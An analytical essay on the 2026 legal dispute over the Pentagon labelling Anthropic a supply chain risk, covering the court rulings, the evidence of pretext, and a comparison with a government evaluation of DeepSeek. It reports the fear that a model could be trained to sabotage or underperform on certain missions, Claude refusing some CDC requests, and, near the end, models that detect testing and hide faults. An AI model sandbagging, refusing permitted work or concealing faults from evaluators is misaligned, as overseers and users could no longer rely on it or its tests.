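American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

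Anthropic later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out what happened next:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that every AI contract allow "any lawful use" |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise he will label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions |
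| 26 February | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth orders the designation and bars military contractors from any business with Anthropic |
| 2 March | Emil Michael, the under secretary who is negotiating with Anthropic, writes a four-page memo explaining the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal designation |
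| 4 March | Anthropic receives the notice. Michael emails Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here" |

No American company had received this label before. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

### The government's case

The government argued that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide how the army may use its product. Michael's memo called Anthropic's terms an "operational veto". He later said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that Claude refused some of its requests.

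AI models are also opaque. A company that disapproved of a mission might train its next model to fail at it, and the department's testers might not notice. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic trains its models to act on values the company chooses. An ordinary arms manufacturer can't build a rifle that won't fire at a particular target.

The government denied that it was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. Amodei had talked publicly about AI safety for years, and officials acted only after he refused the contract terms. They said they would have assessed the same risk if he had refused without comment.

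The evidence was poor, however, for the most alarming claim, Michael's statement that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Each new version is a separate model that the department and its cloud providers test before using. The incident at the Centers for Disease Control involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic didn't object to the operation its executive had asked about.

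The belief that Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle was mistaken by the standard used here, because the department could have learned how its own systems worked. Lin called it "a core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have corrected. Michael had been emailing Amodei for three months and could have asked him. Michael may have believed what he wrote, but he had little reason to check a claim that supported what his boss had already ordered.

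The government's fear about future models is harder to judge. Anthropic could train a model to perform badly at certain tasks, but so could any other AI company. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this.

### How courts recognise a pretext

In law, a pretext is a stated reason for an official act that is not the real reason. The leading American case also involved the Commerce Department. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the department's explanation for wanting to ask about citizenship in the census because it didn't match the evidence of how officials had reached the decision. The Court held that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions".

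Officials are allowed to want a particular result before they start. In 2022, the Supreme Court accepted a decision by an agency that had clearly preferred one outcome, partly because the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the question. Judges therefore look for several oddities that together make the official reason hard to believe, and Lin found many.

The defence procurement law that Hegseth used requires him to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and to tell Congress which alternatives he considered. He stated that none was available, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees didn't discuss any alternatives. The department's rules also require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The government said a reorganisation had moved this responsibility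 to his office, but it hadn't changed the rule.

Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Nearly all the other documents supporting the designation date from 2 or 3 March, or from after Anthropic sued. The exception is a contractor's report from 26 February, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. It contains no evidence of the risks in Michael's memo. Before then, the department had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic.

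Officials had also been unusually frank in public. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Insults on social media are weak evidence, since politicians often insult people they have good reasons to oppose. But Michael's memo, which was supposed to assess a technical risk, also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

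Courts also ask whether officials treat similar companies alike. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. In court, it said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. A signed contract would not prevent any supplier from doing that, which weakens a possible reply that other suppliers were more trustworthy because they had accepted the government's terms.

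Officials also did not consistently treat Anthropic itself as a saboteur. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael thought a new contract was close. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Lin also thought that the designation was contradicted by the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. That contradiction is less clear, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and such dependence is a good reason to worry. It would still be strange for the government to force a company to supply software that it expected the company to sabotage.

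Finally, the government's reasons changed. On 17 March Michael declared under oath that Anthropic might well shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer the government told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". This looks worse than an honest correction because the claim had been central to the decision, and the government still wanted to do the same thing after dropping it. On its own, dropping the claim might be a sign of honesty, since officials should drop claims they learn are wrong.

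The government also relied in court on an internal memo in which Amodei criticised the department. The Information published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so the memo can't have been among his reasons.

The measures were too broad for the stated danger. Banning every agency from using Claude does nothing to protect weapons systems from sabotage, and neither does stopping a defence contractor from using it for unrelated business. The government admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority for the ban on contractors, but refused to agree to an order blocking the ban.

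### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and broken the procurement law. She rejected only one of Anthropic's main claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, passed in 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the government. *Federal court says US government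 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary.

The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The procurement law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law has a similar list but ends with "otherwise manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without bad intentions. On that reading, what Anthropic does matters, "not *why* Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that, on the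 majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable would certainly count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but its account of the majority's reading fits Katsas's words.

This reading makes pretext much harder to prove. If refusing a contract term is itself the security risk, an official who applies the label because of the refusal is giving his real reason. Because Lin's reading requires a fear of sabotage, much of the evidence that officials cared mainly about the contract counted against them.

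The courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract dispute provoked it, not Anthropic's speech. Hegseth's threat supports this view, because he tied it to the contract and made it on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement. Lin pointed out that newspapers had been covering the dispute since January and that the private negotiations had stayed polite. She therefore thought that Trump and Hegseth were referring to Anthropic's public criticism when they both accused it of trying to "strong-arm" the military.

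A third possibility is that the label was mainly a bargaining tool, though neither side had much reason to argue this. It would explain the deadline, the alternative threat and Michael's cheerful email better than a fear of sabotage does. It explains the insults and the permanent government-wide ban less well, because negotiators usually leave the other side a way to return to a deal. Officials may also have had different aims. Lin thought that Michael was pursuing a deal while Hegseth and Trump were making an example of the company.

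After the August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin had ruled on only one of the two laws. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all of that court's active judges to rehear the case, which was still open in late November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive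 in three major cases since 2018.

### The same test for DeepSeek

The signs of pretext are much weaker in the DeepSeek case. In the July 2025 Action Plan, officials told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published its results about two months later. The officials had chosen the target and could guess roughly what CAISI would find, but they had ordered a test, whereas Hegseth ordered a particular conclusion about Anthropic.

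The strongest reasons for suspicion are officials' statements and the unequal treatment of Chinese and American models. Lutnick's remarks show that the department hoped to help American companies. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact with the government, and the plan directed it to look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in Chinese models. CAISI used American models mainly as a standard of comparison, so readers learn only about the Chinese models' faults. If an American model had been unusually easy to hijack, CAISI might not have issued a press release about it.

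Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI dropped any tests on which DeepSeek did well, or who chose the American models. A lawsuit might reveal this, but DeepSeek would have trouble bringing one. American courts generally review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences, and NIST's announcement didn't ban anything. A press release can qualify if it creates a binding rule, as when the Environmental Protection Agency announced in one that it would no longer consider certain pesticide studies.

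### What a lawsuit can reveal

In March, people outside the government knew about the dispute mainly from social media posts, public statements and anonymous sources. Even Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The case then produced Michael's memo, three months of his emails with Amodei, sworn statements and the dates of the documents. Government lawyers also had to answer questions, and they conceded points that an official speaking to a journalist could have avoided, such as that the ban on contractors had no legal basis.

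An analyst studying an AI company almost never gets evidence like this. The dispute over why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, for example, would be much easier to settle if both sides had to produce their messages. But the government compiled most of the official record in the Anthropic case, and Lin's order cites no private messages between Trump and Hegseth. Her conclusions about their motives rest mainly on their public statements and the sequence of events. Judges also answer legal questions, which may differ from an analyst's. The D.C. Circuit decided that the department's fear was reasonable enough to meet the legal standard, which is different from deciding that sabotage was likely.

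### Bad motives and accurate findings

A department can order a test for commercial reasons and still get the right answer. Even if Lutnick were proved to have wanted the DeepSeek evaluation only to help American companies, R1-0528 would be just as easy to hijack, and a company choosing a model to handle its email would still have reason to care. Proof of that motive would be a good reason to check the tests, especially those that outsiders can't repeat.

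The Pentagon's broader worry may also be partly justified, even if Lin is right about its motives. She gave considerable weight to the government's ability to test each model before using it. But the UK AI Security Institute's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that advanced models often suspect when someone is testing them, so a model trained to hide a fault could hide it during those tests. The government didn't present such evidence, and the same concern would apply to every AI supplier.

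An official who really feared hidden faults would therefore want to check models from all the Pentagon's suppliers, including those that had agreed to "all lawful uses". A contract that settles who has the right to decide how the military uses a model can't show how the model will behave.
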